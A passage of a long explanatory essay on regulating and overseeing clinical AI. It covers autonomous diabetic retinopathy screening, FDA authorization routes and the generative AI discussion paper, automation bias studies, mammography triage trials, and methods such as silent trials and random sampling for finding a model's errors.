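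In the 2017 trial, the program had failed on only 4%. Differences in procedure probably explain much of the gap. In the trial, staff could retake photographs and widen patients' pupils with drops, which nearly a quarter of participants needed. The German team allowed neither, because it wanted to test a quick screening that was safe without an eye doctor present. It also used a second camera that the American authorization doesn't cover.

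Patients without a result were older, averaging over 60 against 46 for those with one, and cataracts and small pupils made failure more likely. The operator's practice also mattered. One medical student's share of unreadable images fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months. Under the American label, clinics are to retest or refer anyone without a result, which protects patients if clinics follow it. But if a third of patients still need a specialist, the program saves much less work than the trial suggested.

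When the program did give a grade, most of its errors overstated the disease. Compared with an eye doctor's examination, it rated the disease too severe in 41.0% of the German patients and too mild in 4.8%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* reports a similar pattern in 758 patients. The program flagged 332 people for referral, including 141 of the 142 whom expert graders would have referred. The other 191 flags were false alarms, which implies a specificity of 69%, far below the 90.7% in the trial.

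The definition of disease also changed the result, as it did for sepsis. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* summarizes a Dutch study in which the program's sensitivity was 91% under one grading scale and 68% under another. These differences don't invalidate the original trial, but it tested only one version of the program with one camera, procedure and grading scale, so a clinic that changes any of these needs to check the accuracy again. These studies measured accuracy, attendance or referral, so they don't show how much sight the program has saved.

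### Approval by similarity

The next company with such a program could use the 510(k) route, the one used for most devices that need the FDA's review, instead of De Novo. According to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*, published at the time, IDx-DR became a predicate, an existing device with which makers can compare a new one. Under 510(k), the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use and either the same technology or a different technology that is at least as safe and effective and doesn't raise different questions of safety.

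Digital Diagnostics itself used this route for a later version of IDx-DR, which the FDA (2021) reviewed in June 2021. AEYE Health's AEYE-DS followed in the same category in November 2022 (FDA, 2022). Both companies still had to submit clinical data because the special controls apply to the whole category. In many other categories, a company can show equivalence using only laboratory tests or stored images. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* reports that a third program, EyeArt, had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% in its own multicenter trial.

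Judging new programs by their similarity to older ones can also allow standards to slip. Suppose that the FDA accepts a program whose sensitivity is three points below that of its predicate, because the difference is small and could be due to chance. If the next two companies each compare their program with the latest one and also come in three points lower, sensitivity will have fallen from 87% to 78%. A fixed minimum would prevent this, whereas a rule based on comparison relies on reviewers to stop it.

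When a model will be used without review, it matters whether its predicate was also used that way. A program that helps a physical therapist judge fall risk is a poor predicate for one that judges fall risk without a therapist. Even if the calculation is identical, the second program has a different use and raises a new safety question about what happens when nobody notices an error. The second program's maker would probably need a De Novo request or a predicate that the FDA had already authorized for autonomous use.

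### Changes after approval

The trial of IDx-DR tested a locked program. If a maker retrains its model after such a trial, the model it sells differs from the one it tested. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA. The 2018 decision on IDx-DR included a protocol for deciding when IDx would have to return to the agency.

Since late 2022, US law has offered an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without seeking authorization again.

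The maker of a gait tool, for instance, might expect new phones to have different motion sensors. Its plan could allow retraining for each new sensor, provided that the retrained model is tested on a fixed number of people whose data were not used in the retraining and its sensitivity is no lower than before. If the model failed the test, the maker would keep the old version. The plan would not allow the maker to start predicting knee injuries, because that is a new intended use.

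Such a plan depends on good tests. If the maker retrains its model ten times and checks each version against the same 500 people, it may choose versions that happen to suit those 500. The plan also covers only changes the maker intends, not changes at the hospital, such as buying a new camera or admitting older patients.

### How many devices have outcome evidence?

IDx-DR had a registered, prospective trial with published results, which is unusual. Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications linked to the 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025, and found:

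| Evidence | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Lunde concludes that authorization has outpaced clinical validation and blames weak financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials at many sites, and reliance on predicate devices.

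The other 1,323 devices may also have been tested, because companies can send the FDA data that they never register or publish, and a search of this kind can miss studies that don't name the product. Not every device needs a trial that tracks deaths or readmissions, since a program that measures heart volume on a scan, for example, mainly has to measure it correctly.

Whether a program acts alone affects the case for an outcome trial. The benefit of an assistive program depends on whether clinicians use its results well, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of it. An autonomous program removes this uncertainty, so a careful accuracy trial is more informative. But patients' outcomes still depend on what happens after the result. Even if all 25 abnormal results in the trial of young people with diabetes were correct, the software may not have helped the nine patients who never saw a specialist.

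### A licensing exam for software

Generative AI, which writes text or produces other open-ended output, is harder to test than a program with two possible results. A chatbot can receive an unlimited variety of questions and may answer the same question differently on different days. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments by October 19.

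FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not guidance, and it concerns only generative AI. FDA says on the paper's page that it is not proposing a policy change and does not address whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the paper in detail.

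The FDA suggests judging the risk of each function on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, in four steps:

1. It gives information without directing anyone to act, like a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It directs someone to act, for instance by urging a patient to seek emergency care.
3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It takes action with full autonomy.

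The other axis measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Risk depends on both axes, so a fully autonomous program isn't always the riskiest. In the FDA's examples, a program that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat is less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on whether to go to the hospital with chest pain also ranks as high risk, although it is only information.

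When people use a tool without a clinician, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make its instructions count as less directive. The FDA might also rate the consequences as more serious when the user is a patient, because patients usually can't tell whether the output is wrong.

A device's position on the grid would determine how much evidence its maker needs. The FDA compares the evaluation to the way doctors qualify, since no medical exam covers every case a doctor will meet. Benchmarking would come first, using a large set of standard tests that involve no patient care. The FDA lists ten areas to test, including whether the device recognizes an emergency, admits uncertainty, stays within its purpose, calculates doses correctly and works equally well for people with different dialects. Too much caution would also count against a device, so a chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to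 the emergency room. The tests would cover the finished product rather than the underlying language model.

Then would come clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five methods in increasing order of rigor:

- **Retrospective evaluation** runs the device on stored data from real patients.
- **Shadow deployment** runs it during real care but hides its output from clinicians and patients.
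- **Standardized patient interactions** use actors trained to play patients.
- **Clinician adjudication** asks clinicians to judge the device's output in real cases.
- **Prospective studies** follow patients forward in time, sometimes with random assignment.

The FDA says a prospective study may not always be necessary. It also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device's release if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards, for example by repeating the benchmarks and having clinicians review samples of its output.

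### What the logic implies for prediction models

The main reason for a licensing exam doesn't apply to an ordinary prediction model, because it takes fixed inputs and returns a number. Its developer can measure sensitivity, specificity and calibration directly in the people who will use the model, rather than infer its performance from sample tasks. If the FDA's argument is that open-ended software needs a substitute for complete testing, then a narrow model whose output no clinician reviews should have to pass complete testing.

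Shadow deployment suits prediction models especially well. Dutta and colleagues did essentially this in Boston when they stored sepsis scores without showing them to clinicians. Hidden scores can't change anyone's treatment, which avoids the problem of a warning that prevents the event it predicted. The maker of a gait tool could record scores silently for a year and then count the falls. The number of people with the outcome that it needs is roughly:

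n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

Here p is the expected sensitivity and m is the acceptable margin of error. For a sensor with a sensitivity of 55% and a margin of five percentage points, n is about 380 people who fall. If a quarter of users fall each year, the study needs about 1,500 people. If only 10% fall, it needs about 3,800. That is a lot for a university laboratory, but Apple's data set for Walking Steadiness was far larger.

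The grid is useful because it separates the score from the action. A score that triggers treatment would need stronger evidence than the same score shown on a screen. But the FDA would place a function on the grid according to what its maker designed it to do, so, as with the exemption for decision support, a hospital could stop reviewing the output without anyone asking for more evidence. To close this gap, deployers would have to use the grid too.

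The idea of testing less before release and monitoring more afterwards transfers least well from chatbots to clinical prediction models. A clinician can often spot dangerous answers by reading a sample of a chatbot's conversations, but can't tell that a fall-risk score of 12% is wrong by looking at it. Someone has to wait a year to see whether the person fell, and meanwhile other people are relying on the score. This approach is most defensible where errors show up quickly and can be reversed, as with a program that suggests small changes to blood pressure medication, and least defensible for a program that sends people home.

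### Objections and replies

Many of the objections concern whether the FDA could carry out its ideas. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks that the suggestions for testing before release fit existing procedures, but that the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority. This is a serious problem for the idea of accepting weaker evidence in return for monitoring. If the FDA did so and then found that it couldn't compel a company to monitor, patients would lose one protection without gaining the other.

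Lenz also argues that the FDA has skipped a basic question: it wants makers to set pass marks in advance but doesn't explain how to derive them for a device whose output varies. Even for retinopathy, a disease with an established grading scale, somebody had to decide how many missed cases were acceptable, because arithmetic alone couldn't settle whether the trial had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or 80%. With open-ended output, somebody must also decide what counts as a miss. The FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician, which gives makers a starting point, but the agency itself asks how large such studies should be.

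The FDA's record is another reason for doubt. Its guidance already allows companies to settle some questions about a device's effectiveness with data collected after release, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data in place of testing before release. Companies might therefore plan for lighter testing and then find that reviewers still want a full trial.

Some in the industry want the FDA to go further. Innolitics, which helps companies get AI devices authorized, calls the trade the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a trial tests one version of a product in one population, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The firm has an interest in the outcome, since it sells related services and its author proposed this trade at an FDA meeting in 2024.

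The history of IDx-DR partly supports this argument. The device failed to give a result for 4% of patients in its trial, which gave little warning that over a third of patients in a German hospital would get no result. But the hospital's researchers, not a monitoring program run by the maker, discovered this, and they published it in January 2026, more than four years after they examined the last patient. Use after release can reveal what a trial misses, but only if someone has a duty to look and to report promptly. The trial was still needed, because without it the clinics would not have known whether to believe the results they did get.

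The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is more cautious in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them, and warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay useful products or discourage investment. It also asks the agency to leave out software that isn't legally a device. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but it would exclude from the grid many of the wellness tools that people use without a clinician. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

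### A pilot that lets some devices go first

The FDA is already trying a version of this trade with other digital health devices. In December 2025 it announced a pilot called TEMPO, linked to a new Medicare program that pays for technology-supported care of chronic conditions. Makers in the pilot can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before sale, while Medicare patients use their devices. In return, they collect performance data and share it with the FDA. The agency planned to choose up to about ten makers in each of four areas. One area is musculoskeletal conditions, so a tool that tracks walking during treatment for knee pain might qualify.

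The pilot is better placed than most to make the trade work because it is small and the Medicare program ties part of its payments to patients' results, so participating care providers have to record outcomes. But these patients already have a care provider who is responsible for their condition and may notice when a device is wrong. Good results in the pilot would therefore provide little evidence of how safe the same device is for someone who uses it alone.

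## Does checking every output make patients safer?

Checking every output makes patients safer only if clinicians prevent more harm by correcting the model's mistakes than they cause by adding their own. In recent experiments, clinicians often failed to improve on the model, partly because wrong outputs can mislead them. Review is most useful when the clinician has information the model didn't use, and the time and authority to act on it.

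### What a clinician can add

A doctor can take account of a sleeping pill the patient started yesterday, but a model that scores the patient's gait can't. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) measured how much this kind of context helps by asking 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without the patient's clinical history. With the history, the radiologists' estimates were 4% closer to the assessment of a panel of five experienced specialists. The gain was small, but the study's AI model had no access to the history.

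Clinicians can also catch obvious mistakes. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, describe a chatbot that reported that a patient had a fever, though the case notes didn't mention one. When a physician objected, the chatbot conceded that 99.6 °F is not technically a fever. A physical therapist would know to discard a gait recording made while the patient was pushing a shopping cart. Review by a clinician also gives the patient someone to question about the result.

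### How good does the reviewer have to be?

Suppose a model is right in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong outputs but also spoils a share *s* of its right ones. Review increases the number of correct results only if:

(1 − a) × c > a × s

If a model is right 90% of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer wrongly changes less than about 5.6% of the correct outputs. If the model is right 99% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.5%. A reviewer who reduces errors when checking a mediocre model can therefore add errors when checking a very good one.

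This formula counts all errors equally, but they are seldom equally harmful. DERM, the skin cancer software, misses about five cancers in every 1,000 cases it labels benign. Suppose a dermatologist rereads those 1,000 cases, finds three of the cancers and calls back 50 healthy people. The number of errors rises from 5 to 52, but many patients would accept 50 unnecessary appointments to find three cancers. The value of a second read depends on *c*, *s* and the harm of each mistake, and hospitals rarely measure *c* or *s*.

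### When the AI is wrong

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 clinicians from nine US states on written cases of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. They handled three cases alone and then six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers chose cases where at least one prediction was likely to mislead. Half the clinicians saw the misleading predictions, and the other half instead saw a message that the model "defers to you".

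| Result for the conditions with misleading predictions | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians did worse with a wrong prediction than with no prediction, the usual sign of automation bias. Their checks stopped only about half of the model's errors from affecting treatment.

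Training doesn't reliably prevent physicians from deferring to wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to use ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases.

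*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

The researchers in these experiments planted or selected the errors, so the results show what happens when an output is wrong, not how often patients would be harmed in practice. Other studies found much lower rates. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomized trial in which pathologists read cases with and without an AI model, accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment,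 reported an automation bias rate of about 7%.

AI assistance can also be worthwhile despite automation bias. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would improve average accuracy if it were right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, the threshold is about 42%. Most products easily exceed both thresholds. Automation bias is therefore a poor reason to keep AI from clinicians, though it does mean that they shouldn't be counted on to catch the AI's errors.

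### Alerts and rare errors

Reviewers can also trust a model too little. After seeing too many false alerts, they tend to dismiss new ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Even with the newer version of Epic's sepsis model, set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, a nurse who dismissed every alert would be correct roughly three-quarters of the time or more.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of earlier research, ten of 57 studies that dealt with trust described over-reliance or related biases, while others reported clinicians who dismissed alerts or resisted using the system. In some studies, clinicians lost trust in the system after seeing an error, even though it was performing as well as expected. These findings don't show how many patients are harmed by alert fatigue, a well-known complaint.

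Reviewing unflagged cases is monotonous for the opposite reason, because almost every result is correct. A dermatologist who rechecked 20 of DERM's benign results a day would see a cancer that DERM had missed about once every two working weeks. It would be hard to examine the 199 harmless moles in between as closely as the one cancer requires.

### Clinician, AI, or both?

Everett and colleagues compared all three arrangements in a randomized trial of 70 US physicians. Each physician worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with the physician's. Some physicians saw the AI's answer first, and others gave their own answer before seeing it. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps.

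| Who worked on the case | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians clearly did better with the AI's help, but the differences between the AI alone and the two combined arrangements were small enough to be due to chance. After seeing the AI's second opinion, physicians improved their diagnosis or next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. The trial took place in the winter of 2024–25, and newer models are stronger. But written cases favor the AI, because somebody has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts.

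Agarwal and colleagues found an even less encouraging result for review with an older X-ray model. The model was more accurate than 78% of their radiologists, but showing them its predictions made them about 4% slower and did not improve their average performance. The radiologists did have something to add, since optimally combining their predictions with the model's would have raised the AUC from 0.85 for the model alone to 0.88.

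They lost that advantage through two errors of reasoning. First, they gave the model's prediction too little weight, the reverse of automation bias. Second, they treated it as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading. If a radiologist's judgment and a model's prediction both rest on the same faint shadow, treating them as separate evidence partly counts that shadow twice.

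The researchers then worked out whether the model, a radiologist, or both should handle each case. The model did better alone than with a radiologist when it was confident that an X-ray showed no disease, but radiologists did better when it was uncertain, usually without seeing its prediction. Dividing the cases this way would have reduced errors and saved about $5 of the roughly $10 cost of each reading. Even when the researchers assumed that a missed diagnosis was extremely costly, their method sent only about half of the cases to a person.

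These results aren't unusual. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies. It found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

### Reading fewer mammograms

Breast cancer screening provides evidence from real patients. Many European programs have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial of 105,915 women, AI assigned each exam to one reader or two and helped the readers find cancers. The best measure of missed disease in such a trial is the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading, so the rate was lower with AI, despite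 the headline. This is strong evidence that a program can drop the second human reader for some exams, but a radiologist still read every exam.

In a Spanish trial of 31,301 women, the AI cleared low-risk mammograms by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The researchers also had every woman's exam double-read in the standard way, so no patient depended on the AI alone. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard reading. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the AI strategy called back 5.5% of women for more tests, compared with 4.8% under standard reading, or seven more women per 1,000. The trial failed to show that the AI strategy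 was no worse than standard reading on callbacks.

The trial let AI clear some exams without a reader and gave radiologists AI support on the others. It shows that a program can have radiologists read far fewer exams and still find more cancers, if they concentrate on the right ones. It doesn't prove that the AI missed no cancers in the exams it cleared, because the extra cancers that radiologists found could outnumber any that the AI missed.

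### What prescribers think of sign-off

Most clinicians want to keep the check, at least for prescriptions. Utah is piloting an AI agent that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions from a list of 192 drugs, and a bill in Congress would let AI qualify as a prescriber. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians authorized to prescribe, three-quarters of them physicians. At most about 5% supported letting AI write new prescriptions, or renew high-risk drugs, without a clinician's sign-off. Support was highest for renewing low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex conditions and 14% for those with them.

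The respondents were more interested in what a system does when its confidence is low. Two-thirds (67.4%) would not permit AI to prescribe unless it stopped and passed the case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set level. That confidence also had to be calibrated, and they rated an uncalibrated version as less safe than having no such mechanism. Only 5.3% thought AI companies should be mainly responsible for setting the level.

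But Jabbour and colleagues found that passing doubtful cases to a clinician has side effects. When the model withheld a prediction, clinicians left out 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. They had all confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken it as a sign that nothing was wrong, or focused on the conditions for which the model gave a prediction.

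LaRocco and colleagues also asked who would be responsible if a patient had a serious reaction to a drug the AI had prescribed. In all four scenarios, respondents assigned more responsibility to the developer, regulator and health system than to the clinician and patient. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and the clinician had agreed with its choice. Patients were assigned the least responsibility, although they had consented to the AI's use. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians will accept liability when they can see the AI's uncertainty and make their own judgment. The support for this is slight. When the clinician agreed with the AI, respondents rated the clinician's responsibility only 0.16 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 5, if the AI had reported low rather than high confidence.

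The researchers infer from their own survey and earlier ones that autonomous AI is unlikely to operate without "at least nominal clinician sign-off". This seems plausible, since requiring a signature is an easy way for a hospital to satisfy reluctant staff. But it is a forecast about institutions, which the survey did not measure. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, and people with strong objections may have been more likely to answer.

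One respondent pointed out that signing off on refill requests, apart from any errors it catches, shows a clinician how often a patient is being seen and when the next visit is due. If software handles the refills, the clinic needs another way to notice patients who have stopped coming.

### What makes a review real

A reviewer needs enough time to reach a separate judgment. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient, and at that pace 200 X-rays would take more than nine hours. A hospital that gives one person 200 AI reports to sign in a shift cannot expect every one to get a full reading. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, participants under time pressure did not show automation bias more often, but their answers moved closer to the wrong outputs. The experiment had too few cases of automation bias to rule out an effect on frequency.

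The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the model, such as the patient's history, a physical examination or a first opinion that the reviewer records before seeing the output. The model's output also has to be independent of the reviewer's opinion. In a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, the AI repeated all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had entered them first. When the AI answered first, the two lists matched completely in only 3% of cases. The physician's answers influenced the AI's even though the researchers had told it to ignore them.

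Reviewers need more than an override button to have authority over a model's output. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight has to be someone's assigned job, with training, time and clear responsibilities. Incentives also matter, because a hospital encourages agreement when reviewers must justify every disagreement in writing but can agree with one click, or when managers count overrides as delays.

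Reviewers can't improve unless they learn how their decisions turned out. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, when the model withheld a prediction, clinicians who had used decision support software before left out a share of needed treatments 2 percentage points higher than when they worked alone. For clinicians without that experience, it was 13 points higher. Experience may have taught the first group how to respond to a missing prediction, but they were also older and more often physicians.

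A warning about the specific case may work better than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial of 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT, which gave wrong advice in half the cases. One group also saw the chatbot's usual accuracy and a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated each answer. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. However, the researchers planted the errors, and other models may be worse at detecting mistakes they would make themselves.

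### What can a reviewer check by looking?

These conditions are easiest to meet when the reviewer can see the evidence directly. An eye specialist can look at the photograph the software analyzed and see whether a blood vessel is bleeding. A clinician reviewing a prediction that a patient will fall in ten months can't check it this way, because the fall hasn't happened yet.

| Prediction | What a reviewer can check now | When the answer arrives |
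|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy in a photograph | The photograph, or the eye itself | Often the same day |
| Sepsis in a hospital patient | Symptoms and test results, which may be unclear | Hours or days |
| A sports injury this season | Whether the test was valid, and facts the model lacks | Weeks or months |
| A fall within 12 months | Whether the recording was valid, and facts the model lacks | Up to a year |

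Automation bias is likely to be worst for the cases in the last two rows. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. Explanations of how the system reached its answer don't consistently help, and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Experience doesn't teach reviewers much about forecasts either. Suppose a gait tool gives a patient an 18% chance of falling and the patient falls. The estimate may still have been right, because about 18 in every 100 patients with that risk will fall. Only outcomes from many patients can show whether the tool is accurate, so the main check on a forecast has to be statistical.

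A clinician can still usefully check a forecast's inputs and whether it suits the patient. A physical therapist, for example, can ask whether the sensor was in the right place, whether the patient resembles the people on whom the developer tested the tool, and whether a new illness has changed the risk. But if the therapist were asked to approve the 18% figure itself, the review would be only nominal.

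### Where the check can go

Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Control*, accept that checking every output is not always practical and suggest matching human oversight to the potential harm to patients. They would keep a person involved in diagnosis, triage and treatment. Potential harm is a sensible starting point, but oversight should also depend on whether the reviewer can improve the result, because approval from someone who can't detect a dangerous error doesn't make it less dangerous.

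Removing the check is defensible for narrow image-reading tasks in which the software clears only the cases it classifies with the highest confidence and sends the rest to a specialist. Examples include clearing plainly normal chest X-rays and screening retinas in clinics where patients would otherwise probably not be examined, provided that patients with unreadable photographs get a referral. Removing the check is also defensible when a forecast leads only to safe advice, such as balance exercises, because a reviewer could add little.

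Using the sports and military injury scores described earlier without case-by-case review is not yet defensible if people can lose a job or a place on a course because of their score. Adding a reviewer would not solve the problem, because the scores barely distinguish people who get injured from those who don't. A physical therapist who examined each person would be making a new assessment, and the score would add almost nothing to it.

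Before a hospital stops reviewing a diagnostic tool's results, it should know, from tests on its own patients and equipment, how often the tool is wrong in the cases that would go unreviewed. It should also know how well its own reviewers perform at their normal speed, since comparing the tool with an ideal specialist would make the existing review look better than it is. It also needs to know what would happen to a patient whose disease the tool missed, including whether anyone else would see that patient before the disease became harder to treat.

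The Spanish mammography trial suggests a way to test whether checking every output makes patients safer. A hospital can run automated and human readings side by side for a period, record every disagreement and follow up to see which reading was right. DERM's second reads could serve this purpose if the dermatologist judges each image before seeing the software's result. But 2,000 benign results would include only about ten missed cancers, so most hospitals would have to pool their records to learn much.

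## How can errors be found when nobody reads each output?

A hospital can find many of a model's errors without reading every output, but no single method finds them all. It can test the model silently before release, check the data going in, send doubtful cases to a person, read a random sample of outputs, and compare predictions with what later happens to patients.

All of these methods depend on a record of what the model did, including for the patients it didn't flag. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) points out that medicine has no widely used standard for such records and proposes one called MedLog. Each use of a model creates an entry with the model's version, the inputs, the output and, where possible, the patient's outcome and staff feedback. Trials of MedLog at four sites in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States provide some of the best recent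 evidence of what monitoring can find.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called shadow deployment, a model runs during real care with its output hidden, as in the Boston test of Epic's sepsis model. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an NHS team ran chest X-ray software silently and used the results to choose the software's settings. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London hid a model's predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months and compared them with how long the children stayed.

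A silent trial can expose a broken data feed, a threshold that would flag too many people, or poor accuracy in local patients. It also gives the hospital a baseline for later comparisons. But it can't show how staff will react to the scores or detect changes after it ends. A trial of 1,052 admissions is too small to reveal much about an error that affects one patient in 1,000.

A 2026 survey of silent trials found no formal guidance on how to run them and wide variation in terms and reporting, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in clinical use. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write such guidance, wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

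### Checking the data that go in

Software can check a model's inputs before patients' outcomes are known. The simplest checks look for missing, impossible or outdated values. More elaborate ones compare this month's patients and measurements with those from the period when the model worked well. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* tested such comparisons on data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They detected changes in demographics, in where patients came from and in important laboratory tests. Retraining the model when its inputs changed improved its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic.

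Better input checks might have prevented errors by BEACON, a model that an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, uses to warn of circulatory and respiratory failure. Noori and colleagues used the unit's records to examine the model's predictions from the eight hours before patients' circulation failed. When a patient's last test for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, was less than two hours old, the average predicted risk was 0.18. When the test was more than 22 hours old, the average was 0.01, although these patients were also about to deteriorate.

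The likely explanation is that doctors order more tests when they are worried, so the model had partly learned to treat the lack of a recent test as a good sign. A doctor at the bedside would have seen only a reassuringly low score. BEACON's developers had anticipated this problem and found only a minor effect before release, but their analysis excluded times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when the problem was worst. The later finding was based on only 72 patients, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

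A simple safeguard would be to withhold the score when the last lactate test is too old. Input checks can't catch every error, though, because a model can be wrong about a patient whose data are complete, recent and ordinary. A change in the inputs can also be harmless, so a hospital that investigates every change will waste time.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A model can act alone on clear cases and send the rest to a clinician, as ChestLink does with chest X-rays. This requires a reliable measure of the model's uncertainty, which is harder to get for a forecast than for an image. A 50% chance of falling may be a well-supported estimate if the training data included thousands of similar patients, while a 5% chance may be little more than a guess if the data included none.

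Many tools don't make this distinction. In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 decision tools that were in clinical use, tested in practice or publicly available. Ninety expressed uncertainty in some form, but 68 of those gave only a probability, such as a 70% risk, from which a hospital can't judge how far to trust the estimate.

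Referral also misses errors in confident predictions. A BEACON score of 0.01 would look clear-cut, so a rule that referred only borderline scores would not have sent those patients for review. But the number of referrals can be a useful warning. If a retinal program suddenly can't read a third of the photographs, the clinic knows within days that something is wrong with the camera, the staff's technique or the match between the program and its patients.

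### Reading a random sample

Random sampling can catch confident errors because every output has the same chance of review. The arithmetic is simple if the reviewer finds no errors. With a true error rate of p, the chance that n cases are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A hospital needs to check about 300 cases and find no errors to rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out 0.5% takes about 600 cases, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. Radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues took 2.8 minutes per patient. At that rate, checking 300 chest X-rays would take 14 hours, which is feasible for most hospitals.

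However, even a good model will often make at least one error in the sample. If the true error rate is 0.5%, there is a 78% chance that 300 cases will include at least one error. If the sample contains exactly one error, the hospital would need about 470 cases in total to rule out an error rate of 1%.

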